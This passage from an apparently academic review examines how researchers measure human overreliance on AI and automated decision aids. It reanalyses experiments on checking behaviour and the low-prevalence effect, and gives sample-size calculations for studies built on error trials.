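Guo and colleagues offer a more general way to identify excessive reliance. They compare a person's *reliance level* (the switch rate) with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

The *rational baseline* is the best payoff from always following the same party, either the person or the AI. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's payoff from choosing between them case by case. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. People overrely if they rely on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, and underrely if they rely on it less.

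To explain why someone falls short of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues calculate the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as that person does. The difference between the benchmark and this payoff is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between this payoff and the person's actual payoff is *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. They express both losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark.

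With a 0.90 aid, the person and the aid disagree on 30 of 100 trials, seven in the easy half and 23 in the hard half. Suppose the person switches on 21 of those 30 and finishes with 90% accuracy, as in the 100-trial example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Rational baseline (always follow the aid) | 90% |
| Rational benchmark (follow it on the hard half) | 92.5% |
| Ideal reliance level | 23 ÷ 30 = 77% |
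| Person's reliance level | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% |
| Best accuracy with 21 switches | 91% |
| Person's accuracy | 90% |
| Reliance loss | 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4 |

The person underrelies by this definition, but they follow 55% of wrong advice, slightly more than the 52.5% the best policy would follow. They switch too rarely overall, and they sometimes switch in the wrong cases.

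### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two experiments with very different gaps between human and AI accuracy. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Without help, workers were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Workers' accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 74.6% when they were also told how accurate the AI was.

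Even the 74.6% is more than 12 points below what participants would have scored by always following the AI. If human and AI errors were independent, the AI was right in about 86% of disagreements. Guo and colleagues found that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the rational baseline, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human judgements. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

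They also point out that researchers interpret such results inconsistently. When a person and an AI together do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that the person relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who grade by outcome attribute most of the lost accuracy to people accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) deliberately made the AI about as accurate as its users. Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 65%. In pilot studies, unaided people had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. For the reviews, participants earned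 five cents per correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't reach by blindly following the AI.

Bansal and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone on all three tasks they tested. On beer reviews, participants who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations produced no significant further gain. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as overreliance.

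Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT task and agreed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. But this excess accounted for very little of the lost payoff. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions (discrimination loss). They suggest that explanations should help people recognise which recommendations are likely to be wrong, rather than adjust people's overall trust. The model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* helps explain why relying on the AI somewhat too often can reduce the payoff so little. Near the best level of reliance, the extra cases in which someone follows the AI are ones where the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

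The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. In the main analysis, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows from the data which recommendation was right on each question, so some of the loss may be mistakes that no real participant could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which limits this problem, and reached the same conclusions. Both experiments also measured unaided performance in separate groups, so nobody observed whether a particular participant's own answer differed from the AI's before they saw its advice.

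### The case for counting every harm

A patient who receives the wrong treatment is harmed even if the doctor had good reason to follow the aid. Safety researchers want to count such cases, and they would miss them if they left out errors that came from a sensible policy of following the aid. Raees and Papangelis go further and argue that someone who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well but is merely complying. In their view, appropriate reliance requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

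How much checking is sensible depends on the loss from a wrong answer. A wrong answer about a beer review cost participants only a few cents, so a participant may reasonably skip a check that would be essential in a hospital. If the loss from a missed error is raised from 1 to 20 in the checking calculation, checking is worthwhile for any aid that errs more than about 0.3% of the time.

Following the aid without checking is also justified only if people know that it is accurate enough. In Lijo's example, someone would have to audit 352 drafts without finding a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the 0.85% threshold. Few users of a new system have that evidence, and those who stop checking won't notice if the aid gets worse.

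The number of wrong recommendations people followed isn't enough to tell whether they should have followed fewer. With the 0.90 aid and no clues to its mistakes, someone could avoid all 7.5 harmful switches per 100 trials by ignoring it, but would then leave 22.5 of their own mistakes uncorrected. Counting harm measures how well the person and the aid work together as a safeguard, but it is a poor guide to the person's judgement unless the study also counts the mistakes that the advice prevented.

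### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can use either definition of overreliance, but the definitions support different claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice gets past the person | Rate of following wrong advice, or the number of wrong recommendations followed |
| Advice misleads people who would have been right | Harmful switches per usable error trial, or a matched group without the aid |
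| People follow the aid too often | Reliance level compared with the best level for that aid, those people and those costs |
| People follow the aid in the wrong cases | Discrimination loss, or d′ on disagreements |
| People and the aid do better together | Final accuracy above both *a* and *h* |

Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers test whether people do better with the aid than people do alone, instead of measuring reliance. People who blindly follow the aid pass that test whenever *a* is greater than *h*, so passing it can't show that the person contributed anything. Comparing their performance with both *a* and *h* is a stricter test.

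In the used-car experiment, participants who saw only GPT-5.1's verdict accepted many of its wrong verdicts, but they also rejected nearly a third of its correct ones. Their overall accuracy was about 62%, compared with the 75% they would have scored by following every verdict.

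## Predicting how people's checking changes with the error rate

The person in the 100-trial example responded to wrong advice the same way with either aid. If real people check an accurate aid less carefully, a study whose aid makes many errors will overestimate how well they catch an accurate aid's mistakes, and changing the formula will not correct the overestimate.

The *correct rejection rate* is the share of error trials on which the person rejects the wrong advice. It equals 1 minus the rate of following wrong advice. There are three reasons to expect it to fall as an aid improves: people learn to expect good advice, they find errors less often when they check, and they tend to overlook things that rarely appear.

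### What people learn to expect

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with prompts of their own, and earned 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The price was random, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price instead of their bid, so nobody gained by bidding less than the chance was worth to them. The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

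People therefore responded to the error rate, but only weakly. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstrations, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents on average. Those values span 20 cents, but the bids spanned only six. Some participants may have doubted their own prompts or disliked the risk. Bids also measure willingness to use a tool, not whether people accept its wrong output, since someone who pays to use a tool may still check the result carefully.

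In many experiments nobody tells participants whether the advice was right, so they learn about the aid's errors only by noticing them. A person who catches 60% of the mistakes of an aid that is 90% accurate sees it fail on 6% of trials, and may conclude that it is 94% accurate. Feedback removes this problem, but participants still need time to learn the error rate, because an aid that is 95% accurate has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in the first 20 trials.

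What researchers tell participants about an aid can also affect how reliable they think it is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants were told that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was right 75% of the time for everyone. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. If expectations drive checking, the correct rejection rate should depend on how accurate people believe the aid to be, and should be the same for two aids they cannot tell apart.

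### When checking is no longer worth the effort

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) draw on engineering models of how operators watch their instruments. In these models, people look at a source of information more when it is likely to be useful and less when looking takes more time or effort. If so, it is sensible to check a reliable aid less, which also follows from the checking-cost rule in the previous section.

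If this explanation is right, checking should decline most where it is slow or difficult, or where it takes attention away from another task. Each person should also stop checking abruptly when the error rate falls below their break-even point, which was 6.25% in the earlier example. Because people differ in how much they mind the effort, more of them should stop as the aid improves. A gradual fall in a group's average rate of checking could therefore come from a growing minority who accept everything, while the rest check as carefully as before.

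### The low-prevalence effect

Airport screeners and radiologists search for targets that are rarely present. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether this rarity makes people miss them. Participants missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) report in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear on at most 10% of trials. If wrong advice works like a rare target, a prevalence of at most 10% corresponds to an aid with an accuracy of 0.90 or higher.

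Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news article on research by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, reports that readers missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the difference can't come from harder cases.

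Kunar and colleagues describe a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which two changes cause the effect. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and require more evidence before they report a target. The second change is a shift in criterion, the threshold that signal detection theory separates from sensitivity (d′). Studies usually find a large shift in criterion with almost no change in d′.

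To see how such a shift affects checking, suppose that wrong advice looks more suspicious than right advice on average, with a d′ of 2, and that accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is then ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)]/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages. The table shows how someone using the best threshold for each of four aids would respond.

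| Aid accuracy | Wrong advice turned down | Right advice turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.70 | 72% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 1% |

This person is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in every row. With the 0.95 aid, they would catch about four of the five errors in 100 trials if they kept the threshold at the midpoint, but they would also reject 15 correct recommendations. Moving the threshold reduces their total mistakes from about 16 to four, although more of the aid's errors get through.

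Feedback affects how far people move the threshold. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe several tasks, including spotting road hazards, in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. A likely reason is that feedback shows people how rare the targets are. Without feedback, some people sorting items into categories instead apply a category more loosely as its members become rarer. Checking may therefore decline more in an overreliance experiment with feedback than in one without it.

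Motivation also affects how many targets people miss, so the low-prevalence effect overlaps with the economy of effort. Kunar and colleagues asked untrained people to search 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those participants then missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and the two groups' d′ did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task also reduced misses.

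Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from these thresholds. Fleck and Mitroff argue in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they can change their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared searches for targets at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

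### Six levels of aid accuracy

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest direct test. Participants recruited online looked at 120 cloudy images, each with ten letter-like shapes, and decided whether one of the shapes was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars, so they looked more like an L. There was a T in 72 of the images. In a first experiment, people working without help were right on 80.2% of images and found about 74% of the Ts.

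In Experiment 2, a simulated aid drew a box around the shape it identified as a T, or drew no box if it found none. Six groups worked with aids that were right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of images. Participants knew the aid could be wrong but received no feedback.

The aid made equal numbers of three kinds of error. In a *false alarm*, it boxed an L in an image without a T. In a *miss*, it left a T unmarked. In a combined error, the image contained a T but the aid boxed an L instead. The third and fourth columns of the table below are calculated from the numbers of images of each kind.

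| Aid accuracy | Error trials of each kind | Unboxed images that contained a T | Images where "T" or "no T" was right | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 42% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 16 | 33% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 12 | 25% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 8 | 17% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 4 | 8% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 2 | 4% | 97% | 97% |

Checking the unboxed images is a search task whose targets become rarer as the aid improves, so the low-prevalence effect predicts that people should find fewer of the missed Ts. The fourth column differs from the first because of the combined errors, where the aid marked the wrong shape but anyone who took the box to mean "there is a T" gave the right answer. Accuracy on combined errors is a poor measure of checking because a person can score well by accepting every box.

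The text gives 216 participants after exclusions, but the overview table gives 216 before exclusions and 208 after. The correct number is almost certainly 208, because it fits both the total of 24,960 trials and the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, given six groups.

Participants caught nearly all false alarms when the aid was 50% accurate, and significantly fewer when it was 95% accurate. This is good evidence of reduced checking, because anyone who looked at the shape inside the box could see that it was an L. But each person in the 95% group saw only two false alarms, so they could score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Having so few trials doesn't bias the group average, so it would not create a decline by itself, but it makes the size of the decline uncertain.

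When the aid missed a T, participants found it 66% of the time with the 70% accurate aid, 67% with the 80% aid and 52% with the 90% aid. All three rates are worse than people achieved with no aid. Matzen and colleagues conclude that aid accuracy made little or no difference to these errors. But based on a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, the fall between the 80% and 90% groups could be anywhere from zero to 30 points, so a substantial decline remains possible.

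At the end, participants estimated the aid's accuracy. Of the 208, 98 guessed too low, 68 guessed correctly and 42 guessed too high. In the 50% group, people who overestimated the aid were right on only 67% of the trials where it erred, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. High expectations may have reduced checking, but noticing fewer errors could also have led people to overestimate the aid, as Matzen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who notices 67% of the errors of a 50% aid sees it fail on about a third of trials and would naturally think it was about two-thirds accurate.

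### Other participants and other mixes of errors

Matzen and colleagues ran three more experiments with the same task and aids that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. In Experiment 3, with 587 people, they varied the mix of errors. They left out the 95% aid because it would have made too few errors to vary. In Experiments 4 and 5, with about 300 people each, they kept the equal mix from Experiment 2 but changed the instructions. Everyone in Experiment 2 had a "master" qualification, which the recruitment platform gives to workers with a record of good results. The researchers dropped this requirement for the later experiments because they needed more people than that pool could supply.

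The table gives the share of false alarms and misses that participants caught with the 70%, 80% and 90% aids, in that order.

| Experiment and condition | False alarms caught (%) | Misses caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2: equal mix of errors | 94, 97, 89 | 66, 67, 52 |
| 3: one kind of error only | 78, 74, 64 | 48, 43, 37 |
| 3: two-thirds false alarms | 58, 73, 89 | 44, 33, 44 |
| 3: half false alarms, half misses | 66, 58, 62 | 41, 30, 36 |
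| 3: two-thirds misses | 69, 71, 50 | 46, 39, 26 |
| 4: all images equally important | 41, 33, 55 | 28, 20, 30 |
| 4: images with a T most important | 49, 43, 54 | 28, 29, 35 |
| 4: images without a T most important | 69, 44, 58 | 51, 36, 38 |
| 5: watch for all errors | 49, 64, 63 | 35, 35, 41 |
| 5: watch for false alarms | 29, 55, 56 | 19, 31, 38 |
| 5: watch for misses | 41, 45, 44 | 30, 31, 32 |

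The share of errors caught does not generally decline from the 70% aid to the 90% aid. The share of false alarms caught falls in five rows and rises in six, while the share of misses caught falls in five, rises in five and stays the same in one.

In the groups that saw only one kind of error, participants caught fewer errors as the aid improved, but the effect of aid accuracy, averaged over the kinds of error, was not significant. In the groups that saw a mixture, the effect depended on which kind was more common. With the 90% accurate aid, participants caught significantly fewer misses than with the 70% accurate aid when most errors were misses, but significantly more false alarms when most errors were false alarms.

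Matzen and colleagues suggest that false alarms, which are easy to spot, reminded people that the aid could fail. They also point out that workers without the master qualification caught fewer errors to begin with, which left less room for a decline. That could explain why detection didn't decline, but not why participants in several groups caught more errors from the more accurate aid.

In Experiment 3, the people who accepted false alarms seem to have been a distinct group. When all the errors were false alarms, five of about 33 participants accepted all or nearly all of them from the 70% aid, and 11 of about 33 did so from the 90% aid. Those who wrongly accepted a box responded faster than those who rejected it, and this gap widened as the aid improved. This pattern fits the prediction that each person stops checking once it no longer seems worth the effort.

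An instruction that sends people back to the unboxed images may affect checking more than a large change in the error rate does. With the 70% aid in Experiment 4, participants caught 51% of misses if they had read that images without a T were the most important, and 28% if they had read that all images were equally important. That 23-point gap is larger than any difference between the 70% and 90% aids in the table.

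### A 65% aid and a 90% aid

Gegoff and colleagues used a task closer to some real jobs. Their 193 participants, students and local residents in Western Australia, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. It was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants saw its final scores for each vehicle in the "medium transparency" condition, and also how it calculated them in the "high transparency" condition.

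Averaged over the two displays, the correct rejection rate did not differ significantly between the 65% and 90% aids (p = .11). With high transparency, however, it fell from 0.76 with the 65% aid to 0.65 with the 90% aid, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations of participants' scores (*d* = 0.43). With medium transparency, it did not change detectably.

The fall under high transparency is weaker evidence than it may seem from its p-value of .02, which corresponds to a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .04. The effect of reliability also did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .12), so the experiment doesn't establish that showing the calculations makes people complacent about a good aid. Converting the overall test result gives a *d* of about 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.5. The experiment therefore can't rule out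 either no decline or a moderate one.

The two reliability figures also need care because they cover the Recommender's information as well as its choice of vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as "unreliable" whenever the Recommender left out or miscalculated something, even if Plan A was still the better choice. The recommended plan was therefore right more often than the stated 65% or 90%. At most 42 missions in the 65% condition and 12 in the 90% condition had a wrong recommendation. The combined errors in the T-and-L task cause the same problem, so there too the stated accuracy is lower than the accuracy of the answer participants could accept or reject.

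Ninety of the experiment's 120 missions were identical in both conditions, including whether the advice was right, and analyzing only those missions gave the same effects or stronger ones. Harder error trials in the 90% condition are therefore unlikely to explain the fall. Participants also trusted the 90% aid more and made correct decisions faster with it, in 14.3 seconds on average compared with 17.2. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people had ignored the Recommender's calculations or had read them and missed the mistake.

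Participants could form expectations about the Recommender from the feedback they received after every mission and from the instructions, which described it as either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but imperfect. Any difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the description as well as from experience.

### One aid at a time or several together

Zhang and colleagues gave each participant far more error trials. In their first experiment, 36 students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each completed one session of 400 trials with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one with an aid that was right 50% of the time, and one with no aid. The 82% aid therefore gave each student about 72 wrong suggestions. Students were clearly less accurate when this aid was wrong than when it was right. With the 50% aid, their accuracy did not differ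 significantly between right and wrong suggestions.

On a two-option task, an aid that is right half the time provides no information, so ignoring it makes sense. The experiment shows that people follow a useful aid more than a useless one, but not whether they check a 95% accurate aid less than an 80% accurate one. Zhang and colleagues also excluded four participants who were right on fewer than half of the difficult trials where the better aid was wrong, taking this as a sign that the participants weren't engaging with the task. Those four may have relied on the aid most, so excluding them probably made the effect look smaller.

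In a second experiment, trials with each of the two aids and trials without an aid appeared in random order, and each aid had its own avatar. Wrong suggestions still reduced accuracy on difficult trials, but Zhang and colleagues no longer found that those from the better aid did more harm. They suggest that participants struggled to form a separate expectation for each aid when the aids kept switching.

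*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) supports the same conclusion for several displays on one screen. In the study, 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally often on all three, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people form a single level of trust in the whole system, so the result doesn't show how carefully people would check a 95% reliable display on its own. As in the T-and-L task, the kind of error mattered. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

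In early research on *complacency*, automation researchers' term for poor monitoring of a system that usually works, participants did several tasks at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with alternating reliability.

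This result is often relevant to studies of error rates, but it comes from comparing constant with changing reliability, rather than low with high. It suggests that people can become complacent about any aid whose performance never changes. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability had no effect. This fits the idea that people ration their attention, since looking at the automated display no longer took time away from flying. Many experiments on AI advice also give people only one task, so participants may be less complacent than people in a busy workplace.

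Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, also had people monitor an aviation display while flying a simulation by hand. Bailey reports that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and that people monitoring a highly reliable system got worse with experience. This is the clearest evidence that monitoring declines at high accuracy, and it suggests that a short session may end before the full effect appears. In one of the two studies, though, each participant had only one failure to detect over three sessions, a limitation that also applies to the research on near-perfect automation in the next section.

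### Whether few error trials explain the null results

Some of the experiments that found no significant decline could easily have missed a real one. In Experiments 4 and 5, each participant with the 90% aid saw only four false alarms and four misses, and Matzen and colleagues list small trial counts as a key limitation. In the vehicle experiment, each participant in the 90% condition saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

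However, more error trials would not have solved the problem everywhere. In the Experiment 3 groups that saw only false alarms, each person with the 70% aid had 36 of them. If everyone had been equally likely to catch each one, the standard deviation of participants' scores would have been about 7 points from chance alone. It was 38 points, so nearly all the variation came from stable differences between people. With about 33 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point fall between the 70% and 90% aids runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Adding participants would have narrowed that interval far more than adding trials.

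A shortage of errors also cannot explain significant effects in opposite directions. The direction changed with the mix of errors, so a researcher who lowers the error rate by removing only the obvious mistakes changes both the rate and the mix. People may then seem less careful because the remaining errors are harder to see, they have fewer reminders that the aid can fail, or errors are rarer.

Response times are more consistent across these studies but harder to interpret. Participants generally worked faster with more accurate aids in both the T-and-L task and the vehicle task. But a correct box removes the need to search, so people would get faster with a better aid even if they checked every box. The wider gap between careless and careful responses to false alarms in Experiment 3 is better evidence because it comes from error trials alone.

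Learned expectations and people's tendency to save effort explain the overall pattern better than rarity does. The decline is clearest when people use one aid for a whole session or have other work to do, and it weakens or disappears when aids alternate or monitoring is the only job. In Experiments 4 and 5, aid accuracy had no significant effect on how often participants missed unmarked Ts. Rarity alone should have made them miss more as the aid improved, because the share of unboxed images with a T fell from 25% to 8%. The lack of feedback may be one reason they didn't, since low-prevalence effects are often weaker without it.

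Even if people really do check less when the error rate is lower, they may not accept more mistakes overall. When the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the share of wrong advice that people follow would have to more than triple before they accepted more mistakes in total. In the groups that saw only false alarms, that share rose from 22% to 36%, but the number of wrong boxes accepted per 100 images fell from 6.6 to 3.6.

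## Counting the error trials a study needs

Studies of how people handle an accurate aid's mistakes have few mistakes to work with. In a session of 20 trials, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors. If participants are right on 75% of trials unaided and err independently of the aid, only 1.5 of those two error trials will be usable on average, because on the rest the participant's first answer is already wrong.

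The table gives the counts for four aids in a 20-trial session.

| Aid accuracy | Error trials | Usable error trials (average) | People with none usable, if everyone gets the same number of errors | People with none usable, if errors occur at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 4.5 | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 90% | 2 | 1.5 | 6% | 21% |
| 95% | 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 47% |

The fourth column gives the chance that a person has no usable error trial because their first answer was wrong on all of them. That chance is 25% with one error trial and 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, with two. The last column is for software that makes each suggestion wrong with a fixed probability, so some people see more errors than others. With the 95% aid, 36% of participants would see no errors. Giving everyone the same number of errors avoids this.

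An aid that errs on hard cases makes the shortage worse. If people are right unaided on only 30% of the error trials, as in an earlier example, a person who sees two error trials has 0.6 usable ones on average, and 49% of people have none.

### Participants without a score

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is divided by the number of usable error trials, so for someone with none it is zero divided by zero. Entering 0 would treat that person as having always given in to wrong advice, and entering 1 would treat them as having always resisted it. Dropping everyone without a score would disproportionately exclude people who are worse at the task.

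Suppose half the participants are right on 95% of cases unaided and switch to wrong advice on 20% of their usable error trials. The other half are right on 55% of cases and switch on 60% of their usable error trials. The average switching rate across people is 40%, so the mean RSR is 0.60. With one error trial each, 95% of the stronger half and 55% of the weaker half have a score. The average switching rate among people with a score is then 35%, which gives an RSR of 0.65. With two error trials the rate is 38%, and with six it is almost 40%. People therefore seem to resist wrong advice better when the aid is more accurate, even though their behaviour hasn't changed, and this could hide a real decline in checking.

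Researchers can instead add up the harmful switches in a whole group and divide by the group's usable error trials. In the example, this gives 35% however many errors the aid makes. But the pooled figure gives more weight to people who are good at the task, because they have more usable trials. The rate of following wrong advice avoids the problem altogether, since everyone who sees an error has a score.

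Missing scores can also distort a comparison between two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but a treatment that improves first answers, such as training in the task, changes who has a score. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, note that statistical models give unbiased estimates only if data are lost at random, which they call "a highly dubious assumption". That assumption is false in the example above, where people without a score are mostly those who switch more.

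### How many people each group needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning lowers the rate of following wrong advice from *p*₁ to *p*₂. One group sees the warning, the other does not, and each person gets *m* error trials. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

The 7.85 reflects how much risk of a wrong conclusion the researcher accepts. It is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance, called *power*, of detecting a real difference. For 90% power the figure rises to 10.5, so the study needs about a third more people.

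The middle part of the formula divides the noise in the responses by the square of the difference to be detected. The noise is measured by *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single yes-or-no response, which is largest when people follow wrong advice half the time. Because the difference is squared, small effects require many more people. With two error trials per person and ρ at 0.3, detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes 230 people per group, but detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes about 954.

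The last part adjusts for multiple responses from the same person. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variation in responses to error trials that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is 0, two error trials from one person provide as much information as one trial from each of two people. If ρ is 1, anyone who follows one wrong recommendation follows them all, so a second error trial from the same person provides no new information.

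The table applies the formula to a fall from 40% to 30%.

| Error trials per person | Session length with a 90% aid | People per group, ρ = 0.1 | People per group, ρ = 0.3 | People per group, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trials | 353 | 353 | 353 |
| 2 | 20 trials | 194 | 230 | 265 |
| 6 | 60 trials | 88 | 147 | 206 |
| 12 | 120 trials | 62 | 127 | 191 |
| No limit | No limit | 35 | 106 | 177 |

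When ρ is 0.3, adding a second error trial reduces the required sample by 123 people per group, but going from six to twelve reduces it by only 20. As *m* grows, the last part of the formula approaches ρ, so the required sample never falls below about 106 per group.

A study of harmful switches needs more people because only usable error trials count. Suppose the two switching rates are again 40% and 30%, *h* is 0.75, and the researcher pools usable trials within each group. With 20 trials per session, the study then needs about 288 people per group for the 90% aid, up from 230, and about 471 for the 95% aid, up from 353.

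### How much people differ from one another

The value of extra trials depends on ρ, and few researchers know it in advance. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, express the same diminishing return for any measure averaged over trials. The standard deviation of participants' scores is:

√(σ_b² + σ_w²/*k*)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of people's true averages, σ_w is how much one person's responses vary from trial to trial, and *k* is the number of trials. Adding trials shrinks only the second term.

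Baker and colleagues reanalysed data from several kinds of experiment, including one in which 504 people chose cards from decks with good or bad payoffs. With five choices per person, a researcher would need about 400 people to reach a given level of power. With 40 choices, 200 people would be enough, but going from 40 to 100 choices would reduce the number needed only slightly. Extra trials helped so much at first because ρ was low, at about 0.09 based on the published figures for σ_b (0.15) and σ_w (0.47).

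Responses to wrong advice can be far more consistent than a ρ of 0.09 implies. In the T-and-L task, people in one group each saw 36 false alarms, and the scores Matzen and colleagues report for that group imply a ρ of about 0.84. At that value, using twelve error trials instead of one would reduce the sample needed in the warning example only from 353 to about 301 per group. The estimate is rough because it comes from about 33 people, but it is well above 0.09.

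In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues estimated that stable differences between participants in the correctness of their final answers, across all trials, were practically zero. Large differences in willingness to follow advice can partly cancel out in this measure, because someone who readily follows advice gains accuracy when the model is right and loses it when the model is wrong. To plan a study of overreliance, researchers need ρ for responses to error trials, either from a pilot study or from a range of plausible values.

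### The number of different errors

The sample-size formula treats all error trials as interchangeable, but some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. If everyone in the warning experiment saw the same two errors, a researcher with thousands of participants could estimate very precisely how the warning affects responses to those two errors, but would still have only two examples from which to judge its effect on others.

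Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that when all participants respond to the same items, power usually levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the items and may be low.

To see how low, suppose the warning reduces the rate of following wrong advice by 10 points on average, but the reduction varies from error to error with a standard deviation of 10 points. With two errors and unlimited participants, the power is at most 29%. The number of different errors needed for 80% power, even with unlimited participants, is:

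7.85 × (standard deviation of the effect across errors ÷ average effect)²

In this case the study needs eight error trials. These figures hold only if the researcher already knows how much the effect varies. Estimating the variation from only a few errors lowers the power further.

Many researchers overlook this limit. According to Judd and colleagues, psychologists often average each participant's responses over all the items and then analyse only the variation between participants. This produces too many false positives if the conclusions are meant to apply to other items too. Judd and colleagues mention one field in which studies used an average of 80 participants but only 12 items.

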